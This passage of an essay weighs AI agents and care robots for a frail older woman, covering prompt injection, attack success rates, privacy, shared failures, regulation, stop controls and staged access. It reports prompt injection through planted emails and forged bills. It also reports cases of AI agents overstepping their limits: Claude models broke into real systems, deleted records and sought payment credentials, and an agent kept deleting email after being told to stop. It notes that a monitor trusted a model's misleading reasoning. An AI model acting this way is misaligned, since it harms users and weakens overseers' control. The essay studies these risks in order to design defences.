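Google responded by adding confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and filters that look for planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues had rated most of the risks high or critical, but estimated that defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. But home assistants can do a lot of damage if a defence fails. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes locking all the doors and viewing the cameras.

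Attackers can also hijack a household robot without planting any text. In 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that strangers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities. They shouted racist abuse at a family in Minnesota through one vacuum and used another to chase a dog in Los Angeles. A hijacked humanoid could do more harm than a vacuum, for example by standing between the woman and her phone. Sárosi found less research on the cybersecurity of humanoids than on their physical safety.

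### Success rates and defences

Developers' figures for prompt injection improved quickly during 2026. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. By July, according to The Decoder, Anthropic was reporting no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6.

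| Model and date (2026) | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Using a computer screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, October | OpenAI's test of planted instructions | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's test of planted instructions | 2.9% |

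The tests differ too much to rank the companies, and a very low attack success rate can reflect a narrow test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic mode found an attack success rate of 0.00%, but an outside researcher later succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4, though PromptArmor sells security services and so has a reason to find problems.

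Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can keep trying. If one attack in 50 works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 50 different emails has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

One defence is to train models against simulated attackers. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, then trained GPT-5.6 to resist them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends another defence, which is to require a person's approval for payments, data exports and destructive actions. But people tire of such requests. Penligent, a security company, cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. The assistant should therefore ask only about rare and serious actions, such as paying someone new.

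The best protection is to limit what an agent can do after someone has fooled it. No agent that reads the woman's bills or email should also control her front door. The bank's $300 limit on each payment would still apply even if the forged bill fooled her assistant.

### What the provider sees, and whom the agent serves

A robot's maker may be able to see inside a home through the robot's cameras, whereas a care agency can't see what its aide sees. In 2022 MIT Technology Review published an investigation of images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken inside homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to a company whose workers label pictures for training AI, and workers in Venezuela posted some of them in online groups. iRobot said the images came from special development robots whose testers had agreed in writing to share their data.

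In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had once given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to customers' videos. In 2017 one employee spent months watching recordings of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. The employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, whereas an abusive aide might spy on a handful of clients.

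Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, delete some of what it had made from the videos, and set up a privacy programme that limits staff access. It now offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents Ring from viewing the footage, but customers have to turn it on and lose some features when they do. iRobot went bankrupt in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer took it over. A family that trusts one company with pictures of its home may later find that another company owns those pictures.

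With robots such as NEO, the advertised service includes a worker looking into the home. This is more honest than secret access, but it makes strict limits more important. Staff should open a recording only for a stated reason that the family can see.

A provider may also have its own aims for the agent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with developing advanced AI, partly by altering some requests without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours and admitted that hiding the safeguards was "the wrong tradeoff", as thezvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's stated purpose was safety, and few households would have noticed any difference, but a shop could use the same method to steer customers towards its own products.

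Companies have favoured their own services before. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping-comparison service above rivals in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. People could still see those results and scroll past the top one, but if the woman's assistant orders her incontinence pads, she sees only the packet that arrives.

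Suppose the assistant chooses pads that cost $3 a week more than an equally good brand because the assistant's maker earns more from them. The woman loses $156 a year, which her daughter may never notice. Across 100,000 customers, that comes to $15.6 million a year.

A daughter with power of attorney must act in her mother's interests, but the seller of an AI assistant usually has no such duty. A legislature could create one for agents that spend money on behalf of people who can't easily check their choices. Until then, families can tell the assistant exactly which product to buy and set a maximum price. A consumer group could give rival assistants the same shopping list and publish what each one bought.

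### One fault in every home

A shared failure is a fault that appears in many homes at once because they run the same AI system. Something similar happened in human care early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when staff who worked in several nursing homes carried the virus from one to another. But one dishonest or careless aide usually harms only a few clients, while a bad update can reach every robot of the same model in a day.

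Suppose 100,000 frail people live alone. With human aides, each person has a 1% chance of a serious injury each year, and the injuries are unrelated. With robots, nobody is hurt in most years, but about once a decade a faulty software update injures one person in ten on the same day.

| | Human aides | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary day | Two or three injuries | None |
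| Worst day | About nine injuries in a typical year | 10,000 injuries |
| Worst day in a city with 5,000 of these people | About two injuries | 500 injuries |
| Yearly claims, at $100,000 each | Close to $100 million | Usually nothing, but $1 billion in a bad year |

An insurer could cover the average cost of either aides or robots by charging $1,000 per person a year, which would bring in $100 million annually. With aides, it would pay out roughly that much every year. With robots, if the bad update came in the third year, the insurer would owe $1 billion after collecting $300 million. It would need large reserves or its own insurance to cover that loss, and either would raise premiums.

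The insurer might instead cap what it pays for all claims from one fault. If a fault injured 10,000 people, a $50 million cap would leave $5,000 for each, far too little for a broken hip. If a law requires robot makers to carry insurance, it should therefore set minimum coverage for each injured person and require a check that the insurer could pay everyone if one fault injured thousands.

Money wouldn't solve the problem for emergency services, because a city that expects about one of these injuries a week can't keep enough ambulances for 500 in a morning. Stopping every robot would prevent more injuries, but no maker could send human aides to 100,000 homes within a few hours. Cities should know roughly how many residents depend on each model, and makers and care agencies should agree in advance who would visit the frailest people first.

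Bad updates on this scale have already happened to computers. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Many devices can also share a security flaw without an update. In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man who wanted to drive his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller found he could access about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people, including their cameras. Prompt injection can spread in a similar way. Anthropic notes that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

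### Staged updates and Europe's new duties

Makers can limit shared failures by sending an update to a few homes first. If the bad update in the example had gone to only 1,000 homes, it would have injured about 100 people instead of 10,000. The first homes should belong to staff or healthy volunteers, who can get out of a chair by themselves.

A small trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one home in 1,000 each week, a one-week trial in 100 homes has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while the same trial in 3,000 homes has a 95% chance. The number of homes should therefore grow in steps, with enough time at each step for families to report problems.

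New versions of an AI model aren't always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. The security company NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. A maker that only tests whether an update adds useful skills could miss changes like these.

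Urgent security fixes can't wait for a long trial, but they can run in a few hundred homes for an hour before going to everyone else. Even an update meant to improve security can cause failures, as CrowdStrike's did.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected devices and software. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security. The maker must also tell affected users, so a family whose robot has been hijacked should hear about it.

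The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to design products securely and supply security updates, generally for at least five years. Where technically possible, they must send security fixes separately from updates that add features. This should let the woman's family fix a flaw without also accepting a new ability to lift her.

The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so a robot that helps people stand may fall outside it. A bill-paying assistant that runs entirely on a website may also fall outside it. Because the Act is about security, a maker doesn't have to report under it when a robot misunderstands a situation and hurts someone with no attacker involved.

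### Mistakes without a motive

AI agents lack several traits that make some human carers dangerous. They don't get tired, they don't want the resident's savings, and they have no sexual interest in the people they wash. These are large advantages, because greed and sexual motives lie behind some of the worst abuse in homes, but the people who operate and supervise robots still have the usual human motives. Robots could also make human carers less tired. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home where robots carry the laundry and water jugs, so that exhausted staff have time to talk to residents.

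An agent can do harm while trying only to finish its task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had left the models connected through a misconfiguration.

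Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. It needed a phone number only as a step towards finishing the exercise, and to pay for one it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency.

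When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model admitted that real harm was more likely but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

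In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The same kind of reasoning could still cause trouble in a home, although a home is a gentler setting.

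Suppose the robot has to give the woman her ten o'clock tablets, and she says she has already taken them. If the robot gives too much weight to finishing the task, it may dismiss her refusal as confusion caused by her dementia and give her a second dose. A bill-paying assistant with the same fault might pay a company whose name is almost the same as the gas supplier's.

Agents have made comparable mistakes with office work. Penligent describes incidents inside Anthropic in which a coding agent deleted branches of a shared software project after misunderstanding how much it was supposed to change, and uploaded a login token to an internal computer cluster. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes asking an agent to investigate a misplaced scrollbar and returning to find it opening browser windows on his computer without being asked. That did no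 harm, but a robot that went beyond its instructions in the same way might open the bedroom door to look for a missing cup.

Newer models are improving, but not enough for a family to rely on their restraint. 鲍 reports that in OpenAI's tests of whether models respect warnings, GPT-6 Sol got around restrictions 28% of the time, compared with 34% for its predecessor. The tests left out the external controls that a real product would normally have.

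Those controls shouldn't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. By September the company thought it had relied too heavily on those descriptions. When Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor also relied too heavily on the model's reasoning and concluded that nothing real was at risk. A monitor for the woman's tablets should check how many remain in the dispenser, whatever explanation the robot gives for offering another dose.

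### Stop controls and working offline

A stop control has to work even when the agent doesn't follow instructions, and an 84-year-old has to be able to use it without running across the house. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw began deleting her email although she had told it to ask first. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer that hosted it.

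The woman's robot should have a large stop button on its body and another that she can wear or keep beside her chair. Except during a lift, both should cut power to the motors through a circuit that the AI system can't override. During a lift, they should trigger a simple mechanism that lowers her slowly. Her aide should practise using the buttons, since the woman may forget what they are for. The bill-paying assistant can be stopped with a call to the bank, which can cancel its access without the assistant's help.

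The robot also has to stay safe when its internet connection fails. During an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025, some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds found them overheating or stuck in an upright position. A healthy adult can get out of a hot bed, but the woman might need help. If the robot loses its connection while holding her, it should be able to finish lowering her using its onboard software.

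A robot that worked offline would give outsiders fewer ways to break in and would send no footage to its maker. However, it would miss security fixes, and the smaller models that fit on a robot are usually less capable than those in data centres. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot connect for updates and difficult chores, but to keep on board the software it needs to stop, avoid collisions and set a person down safely. Before relying on the robot, the family can test this by switching off the internet router while a healthy adult is in the chair.

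## Whether matching human carers would be enough

Families rarely ask for proof that an aide is safe, and no agency could supply it. It can therefore seem unfair to demand proof from the maker of a robot. The argument for treating the two alike runs as follows:

1. Society is justified in letting vetted human carers into private homes.
2. What justifies this is the work that the safeguards do.
3. An AI agent with working counterparts to those safeguards is at least as safe as a vetted human carer.
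4. So society is justified in letting that agent in too.

The comparison with human carers answers the objection that an AI agent might do something terrible, since an aide might too. But matching the safeguards on aides would be enough only if those safeguards are the whole reason society lets aides into homes. If there are other reasons, an agent could match every safeguard and still lack something an aide has.

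### Need as a reason for letting carers in

Hardly anyone thinks agencies should stop sending aides into homes, yet the evidence that aides are safe is weak. A clean record only slightly lowers the chance that an aide will do harm, and researchers who looked for studies of ways to protect home care clients from abuse found none. Society accepts this because people who can't wash or get out of bed need help today. Most families would refuse to let in a stranger with the same paperwork every morning for something they didn't need, such as rearranging the bookshelves.

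So an AI agent has to meet a need as well as pass the checks. The need is large. Age UK's *2 million older people now have some unmet need for social care* (2024) gives the figure for England. Social care is short of both money and staff. *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead* (Peart, 2026) reports that 6.2% of English care posts were vacant in 2025/26, the lowest rate in ten years but still about three times the rate in the wider economy. That leaves around 96,000 posts empty on any given day. Filling them all would add one worker for roughly every 21 of the older people Age UK counted, and some of those workers would look after younger disabled adults instead.

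PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* projects 9.7 million job openings in direct care between 2024 and 2034. That total includes both new jobs and those left by people who change occupation or stop working. Better pay is an obvious alternative to robots, since the median worker earns just under $26,000 a year, partly because so many of the jobs are part-time.

*A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services* (Burns, Wolk and O'Malley Watts, 2025) counts 607,000 people on lists in 41 states. They wait 32 months on average, although older people and people with physical disabilities wait about 15. The lists are a poor measure of need. More than half of the people on them live in six states that don't check whether anyone waiting is eligible, and some parents sign up small children years before they will need the service. The lists also leave out people whose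 state doesn't offer the service, or who get fewer hours than they need. Over 80% of those waiting are eligible for some other home care in the meantime (Burns et al., 2025), so most of them have some help but not enough.

These people mainly lack help with washing, dressing, meals and medicines, while the home robots now on offer mostly tidy and fetch. NEO costs $499 a month to rent. An American agency charges roughly $35 an hour for an aide, so the same money would buy about 14 hours a month, or a little over three hours a week. A woman who needs washing would get more from those hours than from a robot that can't wash her. The bill-paying assistant meets a smaller need, but it can do so now. A shortage of carers is a reason to admit an agent that does the work the missing carers would have done, but only a weak reason to admit one that folds towels.

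### A good aide, the average aide or nobody

*In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, argues that asking older people whether they would prefer a robot or no carer misrepresents their choices. The Sparrows would also ask about more expensive human care, or shorter visits from a person. This is surely right for a government setting a budget. But a daughter arranging care for the hours between a carer's visits can't raise care workers' pay, and her only alternative to the robot may be no carer.

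Comparing the robot with the best aide a family has ever had would also be unfair because that aide may not stay. The Care Workers' Charity cites a staff turnover of 23.6% in English adult social care in 2025/26. The average aide is a fairer standard for public policy, but the wrong one for a household that has known its aide for six years. A few bad aides probably account for much of the average risk, so replacing a good aide with a robot only as safe as the average one would make that household less safe.

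The right comparison can also change during the day. The woman with dementia gets out of her chair about 3,000 times a year, and her aide is there for perhaps 1,000 of those. Suppose, using invented rates, that a person like her would have ten serious falls per 100,000 attempts alone, four with a robot and two with an aide. The robot would then make her safer at times when she would otherwise be alone, but less safe if it replaced the aide.

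| Who helps | Serious falls a year among 100 women like her |
|---|---|
| Aide for 1,000 attempts, nobody for 2,000 | 22 |
| Aide for 1,000, robot for 2,000 | 10 |
| Robot for all 3,000 | 12 |

A robot half as safe as an aide would still prevent most of the falls, because it would be there when the aide wasn't. So requiring every agent to match a human carer could be too strict. But the last row should worry her family. Dismissing the aide adds only two falls among 100 women, so an official who considered only falls might approve of it, even though some of the women would lose the only person they see all day.

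### Whether safeguards can replace good will

The second premise, that the safeguards are what justify letting carers in, leaves out the carer's good will, which families also depend on. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), described trust as letting someone else look after a thing one cares about, with some discretion over how to do it. She distinguished this from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they relied on his routine and not on his good will.

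An aide's instructions can't cover everything that happens during a visit. Baier gives the example of a child sent out to post a letter who finds the mailbox sealed. The parent trusts the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge, though nobody mentioned sealed mailboxes. Similarly, an aide who finds the heating broken in January will phone someone because she cares, at least a little, what happens to her client after the visit.

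Nobody knows whether an AI agent has anything that deserves to be called good will. This may matter less than it seems, because good will doesn't guarantee good care. Another of Baier's examples is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has taken charge of something the parents never entrusted to him. An agent that goes beyond its task makes the same mistake, and the family would want to prevent it whatever the agent's motives.

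The more discretion a family gives an agent, the more it needs the agent's good will. An agent that pays five listed bills within limits set at the bank has almost nothing to judge, so reliable habits are enough, as they were for Kant's neighbours. Good will matters much more when the agent has to decide whether a confused woman really means no. Baier also thought that discretion creates a particular danger, because someone who abuses it can pass the abuse off as an honest mistake. Families therefore have a reason to keep the fullest records of the tasks in which an agent has the most discretion.

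One could reply that the family trusts the company, not the machine. Baier would allow this, since she included firms among the things people can trust. But she thought the best reason for confidence was a shared interest, as when a loving parent looks after a child's health. The assistant's maker has an interest in the woman renewing her subscription, which is usually compatible with her welfare, but not when she would be better off cancelling.

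### Human contact, deception and intimate tasks

Sparrow and Sparrow object that care robots would leave frail people with less human company, even if the robots never caused an accident. For many of these people, the only regular company comes from whoever washes them or cleans their room. When the paper was written, staff made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so the Sparrows expected managers to use robots to cut staff hours, whatever the designers intended.

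They also thought that even a robot that does the job perfectly wouldn't give people the recognition they get from a human. When a woman tells a cleaner where the photographs should go, another person takes her wishes seriously. A robot might put them in the same place without taking her wishes seriously in that way.

The worry about hours is a prediction, and a family can do something about it. If the robot takes over the laundry and the aide's visits stay the same length, the woman may get more conversation. Where a public programme pays for the visits, it could promise not to shorten them because of the robot. Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen roboticist, similarly argues in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* that robots in elder care should strengthen people's ability to look after one another and not replace their emotional ties. The bill-paying assistant raises the same problem less visibly. If the daughter used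 to come every month to do the paperwork, she may have less reason to visit.

Sparrow and Sparrow's most controversial claim is that people who feel loved by a robot are deluded, and that it is wrong to set out to delude them even if it makes them happy. They compare this to a life of pleasant illusions inside a virtual-reality machine, which most people would refuse. The objection is strong against a robot sold as a friend but weak against one that carries a glass of water, because a person can accept the water without believing the robot is fond of them. Dementia makes this distinction harder to maintain. A woman with dementia may thank the robot and ask after its children, just as some people with dementia mistake an aide for a sister who has died. Her family can't always prevent this, but the maker can avoid designing the robot to encourage it.

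In 2006 the Sparrows also thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that robots would soon provide much physical care. Robert Sparrow's later paper, *Robots in aged care*, grants that progress may prove any such forecast wrong. Even then, his worries about human contact and respect would remain.

Some residents may want a machine because it isn't a person. Someone who finds it humiliating to have a stranger clean her after she uses the toilet might keep more of her dignity with a device that feels no disgust and won't tell anyone. In a 2013 survey by Japan's Cabinet Office, about two-thirds of respondents said they would like care robots used if they needed care themselves. Roughly four in ten saw not having to worry about the carer's feelings as an attraction. The survey didn't establish which tasks people would hand over, and there is little evidence about intimate tasks. Sparrow and Sparrow acknowledge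 that older people in one nursing-home trial were enthusiastic about the robot, but suspect that they might have been less so if managers had simply installed it. They also cite an early survey that found little enthusiasm for robots in caring roles.

A preference for a machine over a human carer deserves respect, with two qualifications. First, the machine offers privacy only if nobody is watching through it. If a remote operator steers the robot through the bathroom, a stranger can still see the person being washed, who can't see the stranger. Second, someone used to being rushed through a wash by a different person every week may prefer the robot to that without preferring it to a patient aide she knows.

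Sparrow and Sparrow propose getting informed answers through a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of older people would spend time together on the question, hear from roboticists and critics, and then vote. The Sparrows expected the voters to reject most of the proposed uses. The poll would be a good test for public spending, but a majority vote of other people shouldn't decide how one woman is bathed.

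It also shouldn't depend on what the people around her would choose. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study of a camera that watches for falls in a bathroom. When the older person asked for the filming to stop, medical staff gave more weight to her dignity and her request, while caregivers tended to see watching her as part of their duty. The paper also describes focus groups in which older people and carers put autonomy first except where safety was at risk. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much risk is enough to override her.

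### Living at the maker's mercy

A robot could have a perfect record and still leave the woman in someone else's power. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) takes up the Roman idea that a slave is unfree however much latitude the master allows. Pettit calls this condition domination. A kind master may never interfere, but the slave still lives under his power to do so. *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*, an Il Sole 24 Ore essay on Pettit's work, applies the idea to people whose income depends on an algorithm run by a company that owes them no explanation. They remain unfree even if the company's benevolence makes their position easier to bear.

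This is a serious problem for an argument that relies only on the robot being "at least as safe" as a human carer. Safety records count harm that has happened, while Pettit is concerned with the power someone holds, even if they haven't used it. If the robot's maker can change overnight what the robot will do in the woman's bedroom, the maker still has power over her after a year without an injury.

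Her aide has power over her, and on Pettit's view that counts against ordinary care too. But other people can check the aide's power. The agency can dismiss her, the police can arrest her, and the daughter has the bank login. With an AI agent, one company may write the terms, keep the logs, install the updates and control the off switch. A spending limit enforced by the bank, a log that an outside body can inspect and a stop button beside the chair would reduce the company's power over her, even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

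In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argued that people's deeper complaint is about being placed beneath someone else, rather than about freedom. The practical advice is much the same on either view. The family should be able to refuse a new ability, get its records out, and leave the company without stranding the woman in her chair.

### How many clean days would prove the point

The third premise, that an agent with working safeguards is at least as safe as a human carer, is a claim about rates, so we can calculate how much evidence it would need. If the chance of a serious incident in one home on any one day is *p*, and days are independent, the chance of *n* days in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. After such a run, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−*pn*)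 equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three.

| Rate to show, per home-day | Clean home-days needed | One way to collect them | Yearly incidents at that rate in 100,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 homes for 30 days | 36,500 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 homes for 300 days | 3,650 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | About 8,200 homes for a year | About 37 |

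One serious incident per 10,000 days sounds reassuring to a single family, which would expect one every 27 years, but a health minister would see ten a day across 100,000 homes. A small company with a patient investor could meet the requirement in the middle row, but the last row requires a larger fleet than any maker is known to have in private homes.

There is no reliable figure for how often aides harm clients, so nobody can say which row a human carer would fall in, and "at least as safe" has no agreed number. If aides seriously injured 1% of clients a year, which is only a guess, it would take about 300 home-years without a serious injury to show that a robot was no worse.

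Good robots would also often fail the test. A robot with a true rate of one incident per 30,000 days, three times better than the 1-in-10,000 standard, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 days without an incident. Even a robot ten times better than the standard would fail about a quarter of the time. A single incident needn't end the trial, but it raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the maker would need about 47,000 days in total to make the same claim.

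### Why a clean record can mislead

With monthly updates, 100 homes would supply only 3,000 days of use on each version, enough for just the first row of the table. The maker could count days from earlier versions after a small change, but someone independent would have to agree that the change was small.

Restarting the count with each update burdens the maker, but it also gives the maker more chances to pass by luck. A robot whose true rate is exactly one incident per 10,000 days has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-day test. If the maker tests 14 equally dangerous versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Incidents on earlier versions should therefore stay on the record, and the maker should have to publish every trial it started.

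Shared failures undermine the calculation more, because it assumes that homes fail independently. If a bad update would hit every home on the same morning, then watching 8,200 homes for a year gives that failure only 365 chances to occur, not 3 million. By the same 3/*n* rule, a year without one shows only that such failures happen less than about three times a year. Adding homes doesn't improve that estimate, so the evidence has to come from watching for longer or from examining how the company tests and releases its updates.

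If people notice and report only a fraction *d* of serious incidents, the upper limit becomes 3/(*nd*). Agencies in New York heard about roughly 4% of the abuse that older people described to interviewers. At that rate, 30,000 days with no reported incidents would show only that incidents happened on fewer than 1 in 400 days. The correction would be small for broken hips but could be very large for rough handling or small wrong payments.

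Home-days can also differ greatly in risk. A day when a robot only brings a blanket adds to the total but provides no evidence about lifting. Counting the risky act itself would be better. In the invented example of the falls, showing that the robot matches the aide's rate of two in 100,000 would take 150,000 attempts without a serious fall, which 50 women could provide in a year.

None of this shows that AI agents are more dangerous than aides. A robot might be far safer even if its maker can't demonstrate it. Makers can offer other evidence. Near misses, such as a grip that slips without causing a fall, happen more often than injuries and so reveal a fault sooner. Engineers can also load a robot's arm until it fails, a kind of test that can't be used on human aides.

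### Giving access in stages

Waiting for complete proof would keep AI agents out of homes indefinitely, since much of the proof has to come from homes. A middle position is to give an agent access in stages. It would be allowed to view information before changing it, to take reversible actions before irreversible ones, and to handle objects before handling people. A licence would set which tasks the product may do in any home, and the stages would mark how far one family has gone in using it.

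For the woman, the stages might look like this. The numbers in the third column come from many households together.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence before the next stage | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, first | Read bills sent to a separate address and prepare payments for the daughter to send | 3,000 prepared payments, none to the wrong company | It prepares a payment for a forged bill |
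| Bills, second | Pay the five listed companies after a two-day delay | 30,000 payments with no uncorrected error | A wrong payment gets past the delay |
| Bills, third | Pay the five companies at once, within the bank's limits | None, since it goes no further | A wrong payment, or an update that nobody has retested |
| Robot, first | Move around carrying nothing, with the aide in the house | 3,000 home-days without a collision | It blocks her way or frightens her |
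| Robot, second | Fetch soft and light things | 30,000 home-days without an injury | Any injury, or a fault that leaves it stuck in a doorway |
| Robot, third | Carry cold drinks, then hot ones | Trials in which people step into its path | It spills a hot drink near her |
| Robot, fourth | Help her stand while the aide is ready to catch her | 150,000 attempts in which no aide had to prevent a fall | The aide has to catch her |
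| Robot, fifth | Help her stand when she is alone | None, but the maker keeps counting | A fall, or a bruise that the log can't explain |

One household can't produce this evidence alone. The woman has about 60 bills a year, and 60 correct payments show only that the error rate is probably below 5%. Six hundred households with five bills a month each would reach 3,000 payments in a month. Staged access therefore requires makers to share results across homes, and families to learn how the agent did elsewhere before they move it to the next stage.

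Counting injuries isn't enough for the early robot stages either, because there should be hardly any. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues suggest also measuring how long a system takes to recover from faults and how well it performs over the long term. A robot that needs the daughter to drive over and restart it every week has failed a stage even if it has never hurt anyone.

A robot's success at one stage is weak evidence of how it will do at the next, so each stage needs evidence about the new task. Families can infer more from a human aide's record. They give an honest aide more responsibility because someone who returns the change from the shopping will probably leave the jewellery alone.

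The ordering also has a flaw, because an agent that only reads can still do harm. Nobody can undo a leak of what it has read, and a robot that carries nothing still has its cameras on. The first stage should therefore limit what the agent can see, which is why the bills go to a separate address.

Stages can also merge without anyone deciding they should. After six months of correct payments, the daughter may approve them without looking, and the assistant is then in effect paying the bills alone. The forged bills that testers use on the assistant could also show whether she is still checking. Returning to an earlier stage can also be difficult. If the agency has given the aide's hours to another client because the robot was doing well, the family can't return to the fourth stage when the robot drops someone. The aide's visits should continue for some months after the robot starts lifting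 alone, although this means paying for both.

### Who should go first

Testing whether a robot can go 30,000 days without seriously injuring anyone requires people to live with it. If its true rate is exactly one serious injury per 10,000 days, it will seriously injure three people on average during the trial. A robot with a rate of one in a million would also injure about three people in the larger trial of 3 million days, because a stricter standard requires a proportionally longer trial. These injuries fall on the early households, while the households that come later benefit from a safer robot or a warning.

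At $20,000 each, the first robots will probably go to rich households, and a healthy buyer is free to take that risk. It would be worse if a maker offered free robots to people who were waiting for an aide. They might accept because they had no other help, and the company would then be gathering its evidence from the people least able to refuse a robot or to get up after a fall.

Human carers also learn on real people. Every new aide has to bathe someone for the first time, and her early clients bear a little more risk than her later ones. But she learns with a supervisor nearby, and her mistakes affect only one home. Leaving people without help is also risky, as the 20 falls among unaided women in the example suggest. This is a good reason to run trials, provided that the participants are among those who stand to gain.

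Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. In drug trials, researchers tell volunteers about the risks, an independent committee can stop the trial early, and participants can leave without losing their ordinary care. Robot trials could do the same and add automatic compensation for injuries. In England and Wales, researchers may include an adult who can't consent only under strict conditions, including that a study confined to people who can consent would be less effective. A company that sells a product and studies how it performs may not count as doing research, so those protections may not apply to its customers.

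After healthy volunteers have tested the lifting, the trials could move to care homes, among residents who can consent for themselves and have staff within reach. If each of the 150,000 attempts took an aide five minutes, supervision would take 12,500 hours, or about $440,000 at $35 an hour. A company that wants to sell machines for lifting frail people can afford that. The woman with dementia shouldn't be among the first people the machines lift. Her daughter could reasonably let the assistant prepare next month's gas payment, then check and send it herself.
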